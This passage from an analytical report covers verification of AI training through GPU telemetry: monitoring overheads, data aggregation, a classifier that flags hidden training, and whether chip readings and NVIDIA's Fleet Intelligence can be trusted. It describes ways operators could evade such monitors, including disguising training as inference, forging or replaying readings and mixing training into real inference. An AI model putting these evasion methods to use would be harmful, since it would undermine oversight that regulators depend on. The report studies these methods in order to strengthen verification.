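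The results support the researchers' conclusion that LDMS had no statistically significant effect on applications, but they do not rule out a small effect. The unmonitored runs of the second program differed from each other by 7%, so three runs of each kind could easily have missed a 1% slowdown. The transfers on Blue Waters also bypassed the processor, while Perlmutter, when Barry and colleagues wrote, was using ordinary network connections, which need some processor time.

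### Why small delays grow in synchronous training

A delay that hardly matters on one server can matter a great deal when a thousand servers wait for each other. Suppose each server has a probability p of an interruption during a training step, and interruptions on different servers are independent. The chance that at least one of n servers suffers an interruption is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each server independently has a 0.1% chance of being interrupted during a step, the chance that at least one of 1,000 servers is interrupted is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The chance is about 10% with 100 servers and over 99.99% with 10,000. If each interruption lasts ten milliseconds, a server working alone loses an average of 0.01 milliseconds per step, but the 1,000-server job loses about 6.3 milliseconds because every server must wait for the slowest.

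The timing of the monitor's own samples therefore matters. Suppose 1,000 servers each pause for 0.4 milliseconds once a second. If they all pause together, the job loses 0.04% of its time. If they pause at different moments, and the job synchronises so often that each pause delays it separately, the loss could approach 40%. GPU training should rarely come near this worst case, since a sampler can use a spare processor core while the GPUs work through their queues. Showerman and colleagues nevertheless added synchronised sampling to LDMS, which took samples on 10,000 servers within about five milliseconds of each other, as measured by each server's own clock.

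Simultaneous samples also help a verifier see whether thousands of GPUs pause together, as they do in training. But an operator can predict a fixed schedule, which is why Shavit's snapshot scheme used random times. All the servers could follow the same secret random schedule, which would keep the samples simultaneous but hard to predict.

Real training runs already involve waiting, even without a verifier. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined 3,079 jobs that ran on at least 128 GPUs each at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, between January and May 2024. They simulated how fast each job would have run if comparable operations had all taken the same time, and found that 42.5% of the jobs were at least 10% slower than that. Common causes included uneven division of the model between GPUs, training texts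 of different lengths, and garbage collection, which pauses a program to clear unused data from memory.

Larger jobs were not slowed more than smaller ones in this study. This does not contradict the formula, which describes brief, independent delays, because most of ByteDance's slowdowns came from lasting features of a job, such as a badly divided model. The researchers' profiler also recorded only 10% of steps by default, so it was better suited to detecting lasting problems than rare ones.

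Synchronisation can also hide the machine at fault. In one Tencent job, a GPU took 173 milliseconds to do a piece of work that its counterparts did in 92. Yet the GPUs that engineers compared all finished the combined forward and backward passes after about 11.2 seconds, because each had to wait for the shared exchange of gradients. This makes the fault harder for engineers to find, but it could help a verifier, because GPUs whose steps keep ending at the same moment probably belong to the same training run, even if the scheduler lists them as separate jobs.

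### Two research clusters and the trouble with "GPU utilization"

The Perlmutter study and the university study, done at Princeton, both used NVIDIA's DCGM but chose very different levels of detail. The GPU and data totals in the table are partly calculated from the published figures.

| | Perlmutter | Princeton |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 7,168 | 319 |
| Period studied | March 2025 | Ten days in autumn 2024 |
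| Jobs | 75,703 | 7,399 |
| Readings per GPU | 14 | About 10 |
| Sampling interval | 10 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Data per day | About 7 GB, at eight bytes per reading | About 134 GB, as stored |
| Overhead | Not reported | 0.9% of one processor core per server |

The Princeton monitor takes 0.8 milliseconds out of every 100 to read four GPUs, or 0.8% of one core's time. Once a minute it spends another 60 milliseconds saving its results to a local database, which adds 0.1%. Most of the servers have 48 cores, so the total is about 0.02% of a server's CPU capacity. Sheinberg and colleagues also call the effect on the GPUs negligible, though they do not give timings for jobs with and without the monitor.

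Their most useful result for a verifier concerns "GPU utilization", the figure that most people look at first. As NVIDIA's standard command-line tool reports it, this is roughly the share of time in which at least one kernel is running, regardless of how much of the chip the kernel uses. An A100 has 108 multiprocessors, and a program that keeps just one of them busy can show 100% utilization, while DCGM's measure of multiprocessor activity would be about 0.9%.

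This matters for compute accounting because, on the ordinary measure, a light declared workload could seem to occupy the whole cluster while leaving most of its capacity free for something else. The measure should also stay high when a training run stalls, since a communication kernel waiting for a slow partner still counts as running.

Multiprocessor activity is better but not perfect, because it counts a multiprocessor as active even while its work waits for data from memory. Cankur and colleagues went a step further and estimated the arithmetic itself:

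estimated operations per second = share of time the circuits are active × their peak speed

If a chip's tensor cores can perform 300 trillion operations a second and are active 40% of the time, they perform an estimated 120 trillion operations a second on average. This estimate assumes that the cores work at full speed whenever they are active, but it is much closer than utilization to the quantity needed for compute accounting.

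The mix of arithmetic on Perlmutter also gives some idea of its workloads. About 44% of jobs used only the circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which is common in scientific simulation and rare in AI. Another 18% used both 64-bit arithmetic and the tensor cores, so tensor-core activity alone is weak evidence of AI work.

Both clusters had plenty of idle hardware. On Perlmutter, 12% of four-GPU jobs never used three of their GPUs. At Princeton, half the jobs averaged less than 5% multiprocessor activity, and the whole cluster averaged 29%. A verifier could not treat idle chips as suspicious at sites like these, and the spare capacity would leave a lot of room for undeclared work. Companies that train frontier models have stronger reasons to keep their chips busy.

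The Princeton team found traces that resemble large-scale training. One 16-GPU job, which they think was probably AI training, repeated a seven-second cycle for 12 hours with almost no variation, and its GPUs were idle for one second of each cycle. Jobs from the neuroscience and psychology departments also had regular bursts of traffic between GPUs, at intervals from ten seconds to 17 minutes. But only seven jobs in the dataset used more than one server, so the study offers little evidence about how large runs behave.

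### Continuous monitoring at Tencent

*Argus* comes from the kind of cluster that a verifier would care about most. Tencent has used it for more than six months on a production cluster of over 10,000 GPUs, where it records three things:

- which functions the training program is executing on the main processor;
- how long the GPU spends on the forward pass, backward pass, optimizer update and communication;
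- the name, start time and duration of every GPU kernel.

Tencent had a good financial reason to build it. In one job on 4,096 GPUs, unusually slow steps wasted about 23,758 GPU-hours, or 7% of the total. Ordinary profilers didn't solve the problem. When Tencent's engineers left PyTorch's built-in profiler on continuously, training steps took 20–44% longer and the program eventually ran out of memory. With NVIDIA's Nsight Systems, one test run began producing invalid numbers at the tenth step and another froze.

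Much of the difference arises because *Argus* records kernel activity without the detailed hardware counts that require replaying a kernel, and leaves most of the processing to background threads and programs. The training process itself only hands over full buffers. The total overhead was below 2%, nearly all of it from kernel tracing. Tencent measured this on 8 and 32 GPUs, though, not on the full cluster, where small delays have more chances to hold up the job. The engineers expect the overhead to shrink with larger models because the GPUs then spend more of their time computing. If the overhead were 2% at the scale of Meta's site, the lost output would equal that of 1,660 GPUs.

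A record that includes a backward pass and an optimizer update is nearly conclusive evidence that a cluster is training. But the training code marks where these phases begin and end, so a dishonest operator could leave the markers out or put them around other work. The records also contain function and kernel names, from which a rival could learn a good deal about the model and the software, so few operators would willingly send the records to an outside verifier.

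### What aggregation saves and what it erases

Full traces are also too big to send. *Flare* (2025), which describes another system for diagnosing training problems, reports that PyTorch's profiler wrote a 5.5-gigabyte log for every step of a job on 512 GPUs. The system instead records only the most important operations, mainly matrix multiplication and communication between GPUs.

*Mycroft* (2025) instead limits the number of GPUs its rapid alarm monitors. It needs at most ten, even in jobs that use tens of thousands, because a fault anywhere soon slows the whole job. Ten GPUs might also be enough for a verifier to follow the rhythm of one declared run, but monitoring them would reveal nothing about a separate job on the other chips.

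*Argus* traces every GPU and then summarises the results. Each GPU produces about 10.6 megabytes of raw data per step. The software groups kernel runs of similar length and keeps each group's count, median duration and 99th percentile duration, which only the slowest 1% exceed. These summaries and the phase timings total 18.7 kilobytes per GPU per step. For 10,000 GPUs at 15 steps a minute, the raw data would come to about 1.6 terabytes a minute and the summaries to 2.7 gigabytes.

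The summaries lose rare events. If one kernel run in 200 takes forty times as long as the rest, the median and the 99th percentile may not change. In a job on about 4,000 GPUs, a piece of work that normally took 95 to 160 milliseconds occasionally took 6.3 seconds. The alarm for total step time went off, but the checks that compare phases and kernels found nothing because the few bad steps were hidden among many normal ones. Engineers went back to a full trace and found that the cause was software recompiling part of the program during training.

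Averaging over time erases even more detail. Replacing Princeton's ten samples a second with a one-minute mean would cut the data by a factor of 600, from 1.5 gigabytes per server per day to 2.5 megabytes. If the 16-GPU job with the seven-second cycle had run at full activity between its pauses, every one-minute mean would have been between 85% and 87%. The rhythm that suggests training would be lost, and the job would look like one that ran steadily at 86%. A two-second burst on an otherwise idle GPU would appear as 3% activity.

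Storing the minimum and maximum with each mean would triple the data and show that activity fell to zero, but not how often or how regularly. Cumulative readings are safer because they include what happens between samples. A late reading of a GPU's energy counter, for example, still covers all the energy used since the previous reading. A reading of memory in use covers only the moment it is taken, and Cankur and colleagues warn that their ten-second samples may have missed brief peaks.

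Aggregation can also exaggerate differences between GPUs. The same researchers measured how unevenly jobs used their GPUs by comparing each GPU with the busiest one in each period. With periods of 15 or 30 minutes, a short spike on one GPU made the whole period look unbalanced, so they chose one minute. A verifier would need to settle details such as the period length before monitoring began, since either side could otherwise argue for the period that suited it.

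Tencent also keeps compressed traces in cheaper storage, at 443 kilobytes per GPU per step. In a similar arrangement for verification, the operator could keep the full traces and send the verifier only summaries and hashes of them, and the verifier could ask to inspect the traces from a few periods of its choice. The hashes would not reveal a trace that was false from the start. At Tencent's rates, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 96 terabytes of these traces a day, so the operator and verifier would also have to agree on how long to keep them.

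## Detecting training from once-a-second GPU readings

Few operators would show an outsider traces as detailed as Tencent's. Coarser readings would be easier to share, but to be useful they must still distinguish training from other work. Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Sabiha Tajdari of the University of Virginia tested whether such readings can do this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026). Their classifier used only nine metrics that recent NVIDIA GPUs already report, read once a second. They then spent five rounds trying to defeat it.

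### The recordings

The nine signals are the NVML readings of utilization, memory, power, temperature, clock speeds and host traffic. They don't expose weights, data or code, but they also don't directly record gradient exchanges or optimizer updates, so the classifier has to infer training from its side effects.

The dataset holds 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre accelerator.

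| Kind of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image recognition; language models with up to 70 billion weights |
| Disguised training | 421 | Twenty families of disguise |
| Inference | 352 | Language models, speech recognition, image generation |
| Other | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, idle GPUs |

The runs total about 117 GPU-hours, an average of about five GPU-minutes each. Because some used several GPUs at once, the average run lasted less than three minutes. Loading the model and filling the memory could take up much of such a run, while a real training run does this once and then continues for weeks. Some of the classifier's inputs, such as the change in memory use over the first 30 seconds, describe this startup phase and would be of little use to a verifier who began monitoring a run halfway through.

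### From thirty readings to a verdict

The software cuts each recording into 30-second windows, starting a new one every 15 seconds, and describes each window with 166 numbers called features. Of these, 117 are ordinary statistics: 13 for each signal, including the mean, the minimum and the spread. The rest describe changes over time and relationships between signals. Four kinds of feature matter most for the paper's argument:

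- **Mean power** is the average of the 30 power readings.
- **Periodicity** measures whether a signal repeats. The software compares the signal with a copy of itself shifted by 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds. If power peaks every ten seconds, the copy shifted by ten seconds will match the original closely.
- **Cumulative energy** is power added up over time. Within one window this is just the mean power times 30, so it adds information only if the total keeps running for longer.
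- **Power–memory correlation** measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether power and memory readings rise and fall together.

Readings taken once a second can only show cycles that last two seconds or more, which limits the periodicity features. Faster cycles appear as slower ones, so a training step that repeats 0.9 times a second gives the same readings as a ten-second cycle. If the chip reports its average power over each second rather than an instantaneous value, that rhythm nearly disappears. Kimpson and colleagues found in their simulations that this averaging weakened its trace by a factor of about 100.

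A 30-second window is also too short to detect slow cycles. It cannot contain two repetitions of a cycle longer than 15 seconds, and the Tencent job with normal steps of 30 seconds would show no repetition. One feature is meant to detect epochs, which are complete passes through the training data and might last seconds in a small test but could take weeks in a frontier run. Longer windows would help with slow steps, and Rahman and Tajdari found that accuracy hardly changed with windows of up to two minutes.

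The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount. The trees differ because the software grows each one from a random sample of windows and considers only a dozen or so random features for each question. The forest averages the trees' answers to get a probability that the window contains training. A simpler method that adds up weighted features reached 89.8% accuracy on the same data, about eight percentage points less than the forest, so much of the evidence must lie in combinations of features.

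The version intended for real use has two stages. The first forest uses every feature to classify the work as AI or non-AI. The second separates training from inference without the features that describe absolute levels, such as mean power and total memory. Omitting these features makes it harder for an operator to fool the classifier by imitating the typical power level of a different chip or workload.

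### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar work

The random forest classified 98.2% of windows correctly, with a detection rate, or recall, of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. The paper presents these as results for undisguised work, but they cover 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so they must include most of the disguised ones.

In these tests, no run appeared in both the fitting data and the test data, but different runs of the same program could. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted the classifier without any runs of a program and then tested it on that program, accuracy averaged 97.6% for undisguised work. That figure is probably the better guide to how the classifier would handle a customer's unfamiliar software.

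Unfamiliar chips were less of a problem. The researchers fitted the classifier to eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. Accuracy was 100% for every model except the B200, for which the paper gives 99.4% in its text and 99.8% in its table. Fitting the classifier to a single model worked less well. Accuracy stayed above 90% when it was fitted to one data-centre GPU and tested on another, but often fell below 50% when it was fitted to a consumer GPU and tested on a data-centre one.

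A verifier could therefore train one classifier on a good mix of chips and expect it to work on the next NVIDIA GPU, at least for familiar programs. Many of the same programs ran on several GPUs, so the test mostly paired a new chip with software the classifier had already seen. The study included only NVIDIA chips, and someone would have to repeat the work for Google's TPUs and Huawei's accelerators, which have their own telemetry.

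### A small error rate in a large fleet

Suppose 100,000 GPUs are all doing permitted work. At the reported false-alarm rate, one pass over them produces

100,000 × 0.0306 = 3,060 flags

A new window every 15 seconds means 5,760 passes and about 17.6 million flags a day, too many for any inspectorate to investigate one by one.

Most of the classifier's flags would also be wrong where hidden training is rare. In the tests, 97.4% of flags were correct, but more than half of the test data was training. If 1,000 of the 100,000 GPUs were secretly training, the classifier would flag about 989 of them and 3,029 of the other 99,000, so about a quarter of the flags would be correct.

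Waiting for repeated flags is an obvious improvement. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, raised an alarm only when a detector had flagged three of five successive windows. If errors were independent and each had probability p = 0.0306, the chance of at least three in five windows would be

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.027%

That would reduce the 3,060 flags to about 27 alarms. Each set of five separate 30-second windows takes two and a half minutes, so the fleet would still produce nearly 16,000 alarms a day. Kimpson used a current probe on one GPU and got a single alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One event gives only a rough estimate of the rate, but at that rate 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,400 alarms an hour.

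Errors are unlikely to be independent across windows, because an inference program that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next. The test set contained about 56 permitted workloads, and a classifier that always misclassified two of them and none of the others would have a false-alarm rate close to 3%. Observing more windows would not remove such errors, but the verifier could investigate each misclassified program just once, even if 5,000 GPUs were flagged for running it.

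Grouping flags by job also suits frontier training because those jobs use so many GPUs. If errors were random, a permitted job on 10,000 GPUs would produce about 306 flags per pass, while a training job would produce about 9,890. If the verifier classified a job as training only when at least half of its GPUs were flagged, random errors would almost never change the result. However, the verifier would need to know which GPUs belong to which job, and the scheduler's records come from the operator.

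The 3.06% rate does not cover inference servers with many simultaneous users, which Rahman and Tajdari list among the workloads they did not test. Most GPUs at an AI company that had stopped training would be running such servers, so the false-alarm rate for the most important kind of permitted work is still unknown. No alarm rule can fix this gap, though a verifier could raise the probability needed for a flag until false alarms became manageable, and would then miss more training.

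Collecting the readings takes little bandwidth, since nine four-byte readings a second from each of 100,000 GPUs come to only 3.6 megabytes per second. Labels and message formatting can increase this a hundredfold, to 360 megabytes per second if each reading is sent in a 400-character message like the ones on Perlmutter. Classifying the windows on each server and sending a one-byte result per GPU every 15 seconds would need less than 7 kilobytes per second. This would also reveal less about the operator's activities, but the verifier would have no raw readings to examine after a flag.

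### Five rounds of disguise

In each round of testing, the researchers devised new ways to disguise training, tried them against the existing classifier, and then refitted it with examples of the new disguises. They grouped the disguises into twenty families. The table gives detection rates, with ranges where results varied between disguises.

| Round | Broad class of disguise | Classifier fitted only to undisguised work | Previous round's classifier | Refitted classifier, disguise left out |
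|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manipulating utilization | 6–96% | – | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating non-AI work | 0–91% | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training look like inference | 52–60% | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined methods on one GPU | 19–100% | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Methods that use several GPUs | 72–100% | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Methods designed with knowledge of the classifier | – | 6–100% | 43–87% |

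A classifier fitted without examples of disguise was easy to fool, and it completely missed one disguise in the second round. After refitting, the classifier detected every disguise it had examples of. The last column shows how often it detected a family of disguises that the researchers had left out of the fitting data. These results are more informative, because a real operator could invent a new disguise.

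The detection rate in this test averaged 95.2% over the 18 families in the first four rounds and 92.2% over all 20. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* later gave the average over the 20 families as 98.2%, but that is the accuracy for the whole dataset. The 95.2% and 92.2% averages both overstate how well the monitor would do against a sensible evader, because they weight every family equally and the evader would choose the one that is hardest to detect. Five families had detection rates below 90%. The lowest rate in the first four rounds was 59.1%, for one way of manipulating utilization.

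In the fifth round, the researchers gave the evader full knowledge of the fourth-round classifier. Some disguises then avoided detection 94% of the time. Refitting the classifier helped, but it still detected unfamiliar disguises only 87.4% of the time for training that changes the whole model and 42.6% for low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario for governance, equivalent to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator.

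However, this could easily be the normal situation. Rahman and Tajdari have released their classifier and invited others to attack it, so an evader could practise on a classifier much like the regulator's. In an agreement between rival states, both sides would probably insist on examining the monitor, as Baker and colleagues propose. A verifier could still keep some details secret, such as when each window starts, how long it lasts and which extra examples were used in the latest refit. Nobody has tested how much this would help.

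A long training run's chance of escaping detection depends on how the 43% detection rate varies between versions of the disguise, so it is not simply 57%. If each window had an independent 43% chance of being flagged, an hour of 120 separate windows would produce about 51 flags, which would be easy to distinguish from the fewer than four produced by permitted work. But if the classifier flagged some versions almost always and others almost never, an operator who found a version that was rarely flagged could use it for months. The three versions tested in this family are too few to show which is more likely.

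The paper also doesn't give a false-alarm rate for each round. A stricter classifier is likely to flag more genuine inference as disguised training comes to resemble it more closely. In the third round, detection rose from about half to 87% or more, and a verifier would want to know how many more honest customers were flagged as a result.

### How far the energy argument goes

Rahman and Tajdari think the contest favours the verifier for a physical reason. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so training on a token costs about three times as much as inference:

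inference = F

training = F + 2F = 3F

For a model with 70 billion weights, F is about 140 billion operations per token, and training takes about 420 billion per token. An operator can spread this work over time or mix it with other work, but cannot avoid it without training less. The researchers expect energy to become a more important sign of training as evaders learn to hide other signs.

The arithmetic is sound, but it concerns energy per token, and a power reading does not include the number of tokens. A GPU could use the same energy for three tokens of inference or one of training. Suppose an operator claims to have served 300 million tokens but served 100 million and trained on 67 million. The total computation is almost identical, since 100 + 3 × 67 = 301. The verifier would need an independent count of the tokens served to expose the false claim.

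The energy used per operation also varies with the number format, the chip's voltage and even the values the chip multiplies, all of which the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* tested an A100 with pairs of runs that used the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work. The hidden work reached 41% of the chip's capacity. In the worst case, the paper could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of capacity, a figure that can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. The limit fell to 5.9% only under several generous assumptions, including a way to observe the chip's clock that nobody can yet deploy. Total energy is therefore weak evidence of how much undeclared work took place.

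Energy may not explain the classifier's success either, because the two-stage version discards mean power before it separates training from inference and relies on patterns over time. The energy argument is also weaker for low-rank adaptation. About half of the computation in a normal backward pass produces gradients for the weights, and a run that leaves nearly all the weights fixed can skip most of it. Such a run should therefore need closer to 2F of computation than 3F.

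The energy argument works better as a statement about the cost of hiding. Suppose an operator mixes each batch of training with N batches of inference of the same size. Training then accounts for 3 / (3 + N) of the computation:

| Inference batches per training batch | Share of computation used for training | GPUs needed to train at the original speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 1.7 times as many |
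| 5 | 38% | 2.7 times as many |
| 10 | 23% | 4.3 times as many |
| 20 | 13% | 7.7 times as many |

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* tested four ways of disguising training on an H200 GPU. They reduced training throughput by between 28.1% and 69.3%, so the same training would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that such costs make hiding uneconomic at frontier scale. This is plausible for a company that has to run useless inference as cover, but a company with millions of customers has real inference to run, which those customers pay for. If it used 13% of the computation of 100,000 GPUs for training, that would be equivalent to 13,000 GPUs, which is within Barnett's range for training a frontier model. Coordinating a run spread so thinly would be slow and difficult, and the classifier detected an average of 87.3% of this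 kind of mixing even when it had no examples of it. Even so, the burden would be mostly delay and engineering effort. A government that badly wanted the model might accept much more expense and delay than a company would.

Some disguises also leave evidence outside the GPU. The researchers connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the GPU's own for 49 workloads. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts. Four families of disguise kept the main processor busy, which raised this to between 180 and 230 watts. NVML did not register the extra power, but the plug did. An increase of 100 watts or more is easy to notice on a desktop but would be harder to detect on a server with eight data-centre GPUs, each of which can draw several hundred watts.

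### From eight GPUs to a frontier cluster

None of the experiments used more than eight GPUs, all in one machine. That is enough to train a model with 70 billion weights, with real exchanges of gradients between GPUs. The results were best with several GPUs, where the classifier detected each of the four families of disguise at least 99.6% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that communication between GPUs produces additional signals that the classifier can use and an evader would have to hide.

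That explanation is reasonable, but the paper also claims that the classifier recognises particular patterns of traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. NVLink traffic is not one of the nine signals, so the classifier could only detect it indirectly, for instance through dips in power while GPUs wait for each other. All four multi-GPU families also date from the fourth round, before the evader could study the classifier. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the classifier would catch a well-informed operator with several GPUs, which is the case that matters most for a treaty.

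A GPU in a very large run still performs forward passes, backward passes and optimizer updates, so many of its readings should resemble those from an eight-GPU run. But in the larger run, gradients have to cross a network between servers, steps can last much longer, and faults or slow machines interrupt the regular pattern of steps. An operator with thousands of GPUs also has more ways to divide the work. The researchers disguised training only through PyTorch, a standard AI programming framework, while a frontier developer could write its own kernels and control the chip's activity much more closely.

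Even modest rules would apply to clusters larger than the machines in the study. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a proposed international agreement that would require registering any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A server with eight H100s has half that threshold, and Meta's site has more than 10,000 times as many GPUs as the largest machine in the study.

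The classifier labels each window using one GPU's readings, so it does not use the pauses that thousands of GPUs share in a large run. Testing how much those pauses would improve detection would require labelled recordings of both training and ordinary inference for customers from a large cluster. Companies such as Tencent already have monitoring systems that could produce these recordings. All of these methods also require that the GPU's reported readings have not been falsified, which Rahman and Tajdari assume.

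## Whether the chip's own readings can be trusted

GPU telemetry passes through several programs before a verifier sees it. Firmware inside the chip measures power, temperature and activity. NVIDIA's driver fetches the values, and the NVML library passes them to a monitoring program, which sends them over the network. The driver and everything after it run on the server's main processor, where an operator with administrator rights can alter the values. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that a privileged host can also reset, forge or suppress the counters on the chip, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its own activity.

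An operator could forge readings by replaying ones recorded earlier from a real inference server. Invented numbers might be too smooth, but replayed readings would have the irregularities of genuine ones. A classifier would label them as inference even if the GPU was doing something else. The accuracy of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier on genuine readings does not protect against this.

### Who administers the server

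How much this matters depends on who is under suspicion. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* considers two kinds of evader. The first is a cloud tenant, who rents GPU time and controls only the programs they run. The cloud provider controls the operating system and the hardware, so if the provider is also the verifier, the tenant never handles the readings.

Existing GPUs are probably good enough for that case, which is useful because a developer might split a training run between several cloud companies to stay below the reporting threshold at each. Catching this requires every provider to recognise training on its own machines. However, a tenant who rents whole servers and administers their operating systems has much the same opportunity to forge readings as an owner.

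The second evader owns or operates the hardware and wants to hide training from an outside regulator. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold for this evader only if the hardware provides three protections.

### What the three protections guarantee

The first is a protected read path. The monitor must read its values from a place that the operator's software can't change, such as an isolated area at the boundary of the GPU's firmware. Otherwise, an operator can substitute false values before the monitor reads them, and everything later in the chain will pass them on unchanged.

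The second is an authenticated channel. The GPU signs its readings with a secret key built into the hardware, so the verifier can tell whether anyone changed them on the way. A signature alone doesn't stop an operator from sending old readings again, because a genuine recording from last Tuesday still carries a genuine signature. The verifier therefore sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the GPU includes it in what it signs:

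signed message = readings + time + nonce + signature over all three

An operator can't pass off an old message as a current one, because the old message won't contain the current nonce. A 32-byte nonce and a 64-byte signature would add about 9% to the 1,080 bytes that nine four-byte readings a second produce in 30 seconds. The difficult part is keeping the signing key from an operator who has the chip in its own building.

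The third protection is verified monitoring software. When the monitor starts, the hardware checks that the monitor's code and the classifier's settings are the approved ones, and attests to the result. Without this check, the operator could install a version that labels every workload as inference.

The protections depend on each other. If the GPU signs its readings but the read path is unprotected, it could sign false numbers. If the read path is also protected but the software is unverified, correct readings could still produce a false verdict. A verifier who received the raw signed readings could run the classifier elsewhere, and would then need software verification much less.

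### What current GPUs can sign

Some NVIDIA GPUs can already attest to their identity and firmware. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes how software collects evidence from the chip and compares it with official signed reference values. The command-line tool described in NVIDIA's *Introduction* to attestation accepts a nonce, which lets a verifier check that the evidence is fresh.

This shows that a genuine NVIDIA chip is running known firmware, which is a good foundation for the first two protections. It does not show what the chip has been computing or whether a power reading sent by the host is true. Rahman and Tajdari point to designs that would go further, including those that O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues evaluated in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). One of these is attestation of the workload itself. Rahman and Tajdari treat building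 such hardware as the next problem to solve.

Monfared and colleagues doubt that existing secure hardware would withstand a well-resourced operator. They list repeated successful attacks on the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, and a recent low-cost attack that also broke NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which is meant to shield a workload from the machine's owner. NVIDIA does not design that mode to resist advanced physical attacks. This limit is reasonable for a bank renting a cloud server, but a government concealing training in its own data centre could have physical access to the chips for years.

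### Fleet Intelligence: telemetry that leaves the building

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is a free, opt-in monitoring service for data-centre operators. NVIDIA introduced it in 2025 and released it generally in May 2026. The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server. The agent reads data from the hardware without changing its settings and sends the data to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs.

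The readings listed in NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* include all nine signals that Rahman and Tajdari used, as well as tensor-core activity, memory activity, the bytes sent and received over the links between GPUs, and a running total of energy. The agent also records each GPU's serial number, the server's network addresses and the time of its last restart.

None of these fields records the type of workload, so a verifier would have to add a classifier to identify it. NVIDIA says some readings help analyse training or inference performance, but the service's stated purposes are inventory, health and integrity.

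The data might be too sparse. A sample configuration from NVIDIA collects readings every two minutes and switches off the group of profiling counters, which appears to include tensor activity and link traffic. That would give 720 readings per GPU per day, compared with 86,400 at Rahman and Tajdari's rate, and would not show the rhythm of training steps. The operator can change the interval, so an agreement would need to specify it.

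NVIDIA's *Usage* guide says the agent should take less than 500 megabytes of memory and 1% of the processor, or more on servers with many GPUs. These figures come from the guide's troubleshooting advice and don't measure how much the agent slows training, but they are plausible given how little processor time the Princeton monitor needed.

The data goes first to NVIDIA, and the customer views it on a dashboard. NVIDIA's *Settings* page gives a default retention period of 365 days and mentions sharing between organisations. The arrangement may suit an American regulator, but a rival state would have good reason to object to an American company holding a year of power and activity readings from that state's chips.

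### How the service checks identity

Fleet Intelligence uses NVIDIA's attestation system to check each GPU daily or on demand. According to NVIDIA, the chip measures its configuration and signs the measurements, and a separate NVIDIA service compares them with the expected values to give a pass or fail. Attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, gets monitoring without attestation.

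The signatures cover this integrity evidence. NVIDIA describes no similar signature for the telemetry, which the agent gets from ordinary NVIDIA software on the host, as *Architecture* explains. Set against the three protections, the service looks like this:

| Protection | What it would prevent | What Fleet Intelligence offers |
|---|---|---|
| Protected read path | False values at the source | The agent reads through software that the operator administers |
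| Signed, fresh readings | Altered or repeated telemetry | Signed evidence of the chip's identity and configuration, on the two newest generations |
| Verified monitoring software | An altered agent or classifier | Public source code, without a described check that the running copy matches it |

Publishing the agent's source code lets operators confirm what it collects, which is part of the "filterability" that some arms-control writers want. It helps the verifier less, because the verifier needs to know what is running on a server in someone else's building.

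An operator can also stop the agent or remove its enrolment, after which it sends nothing. This is a smaller problem than forgery, because missing data is easy to notice, whereas false readings that arrive on time would leave no gap. A rule could treat an unexplained gap as a violation and require an inspection.

### Location, and the new rule for foreign clouds

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators. The purpose, as quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, is to let customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

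NVIDIA said the service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is only about 20% more than the 83,000 at one Meta site, so the rule could expand coverage considerably. But Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows when the requirement takes effect, which chip generations it covers or what happens to companies that refuse. NVIDIA will also inspect equipment at customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that NVIDIA has disclosed no penalties or enforcement procedures.

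It is also unclear how the location check will work. The agent sends the server's public internet address, which gives a rough location, and a "compute zone", a label the operator types in. Neither is strong evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* relays a Reuters report that the software can also estimate location by timing messages between the GPU's server and NVIDIA's servers, about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation. NVIDIA had not formally confirmed this. According to TechInformed, the company planned to offer the location feature first on Blackwell chips because they have stronger attestation. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that NVIDIA has still not said which method auditors will rely on.

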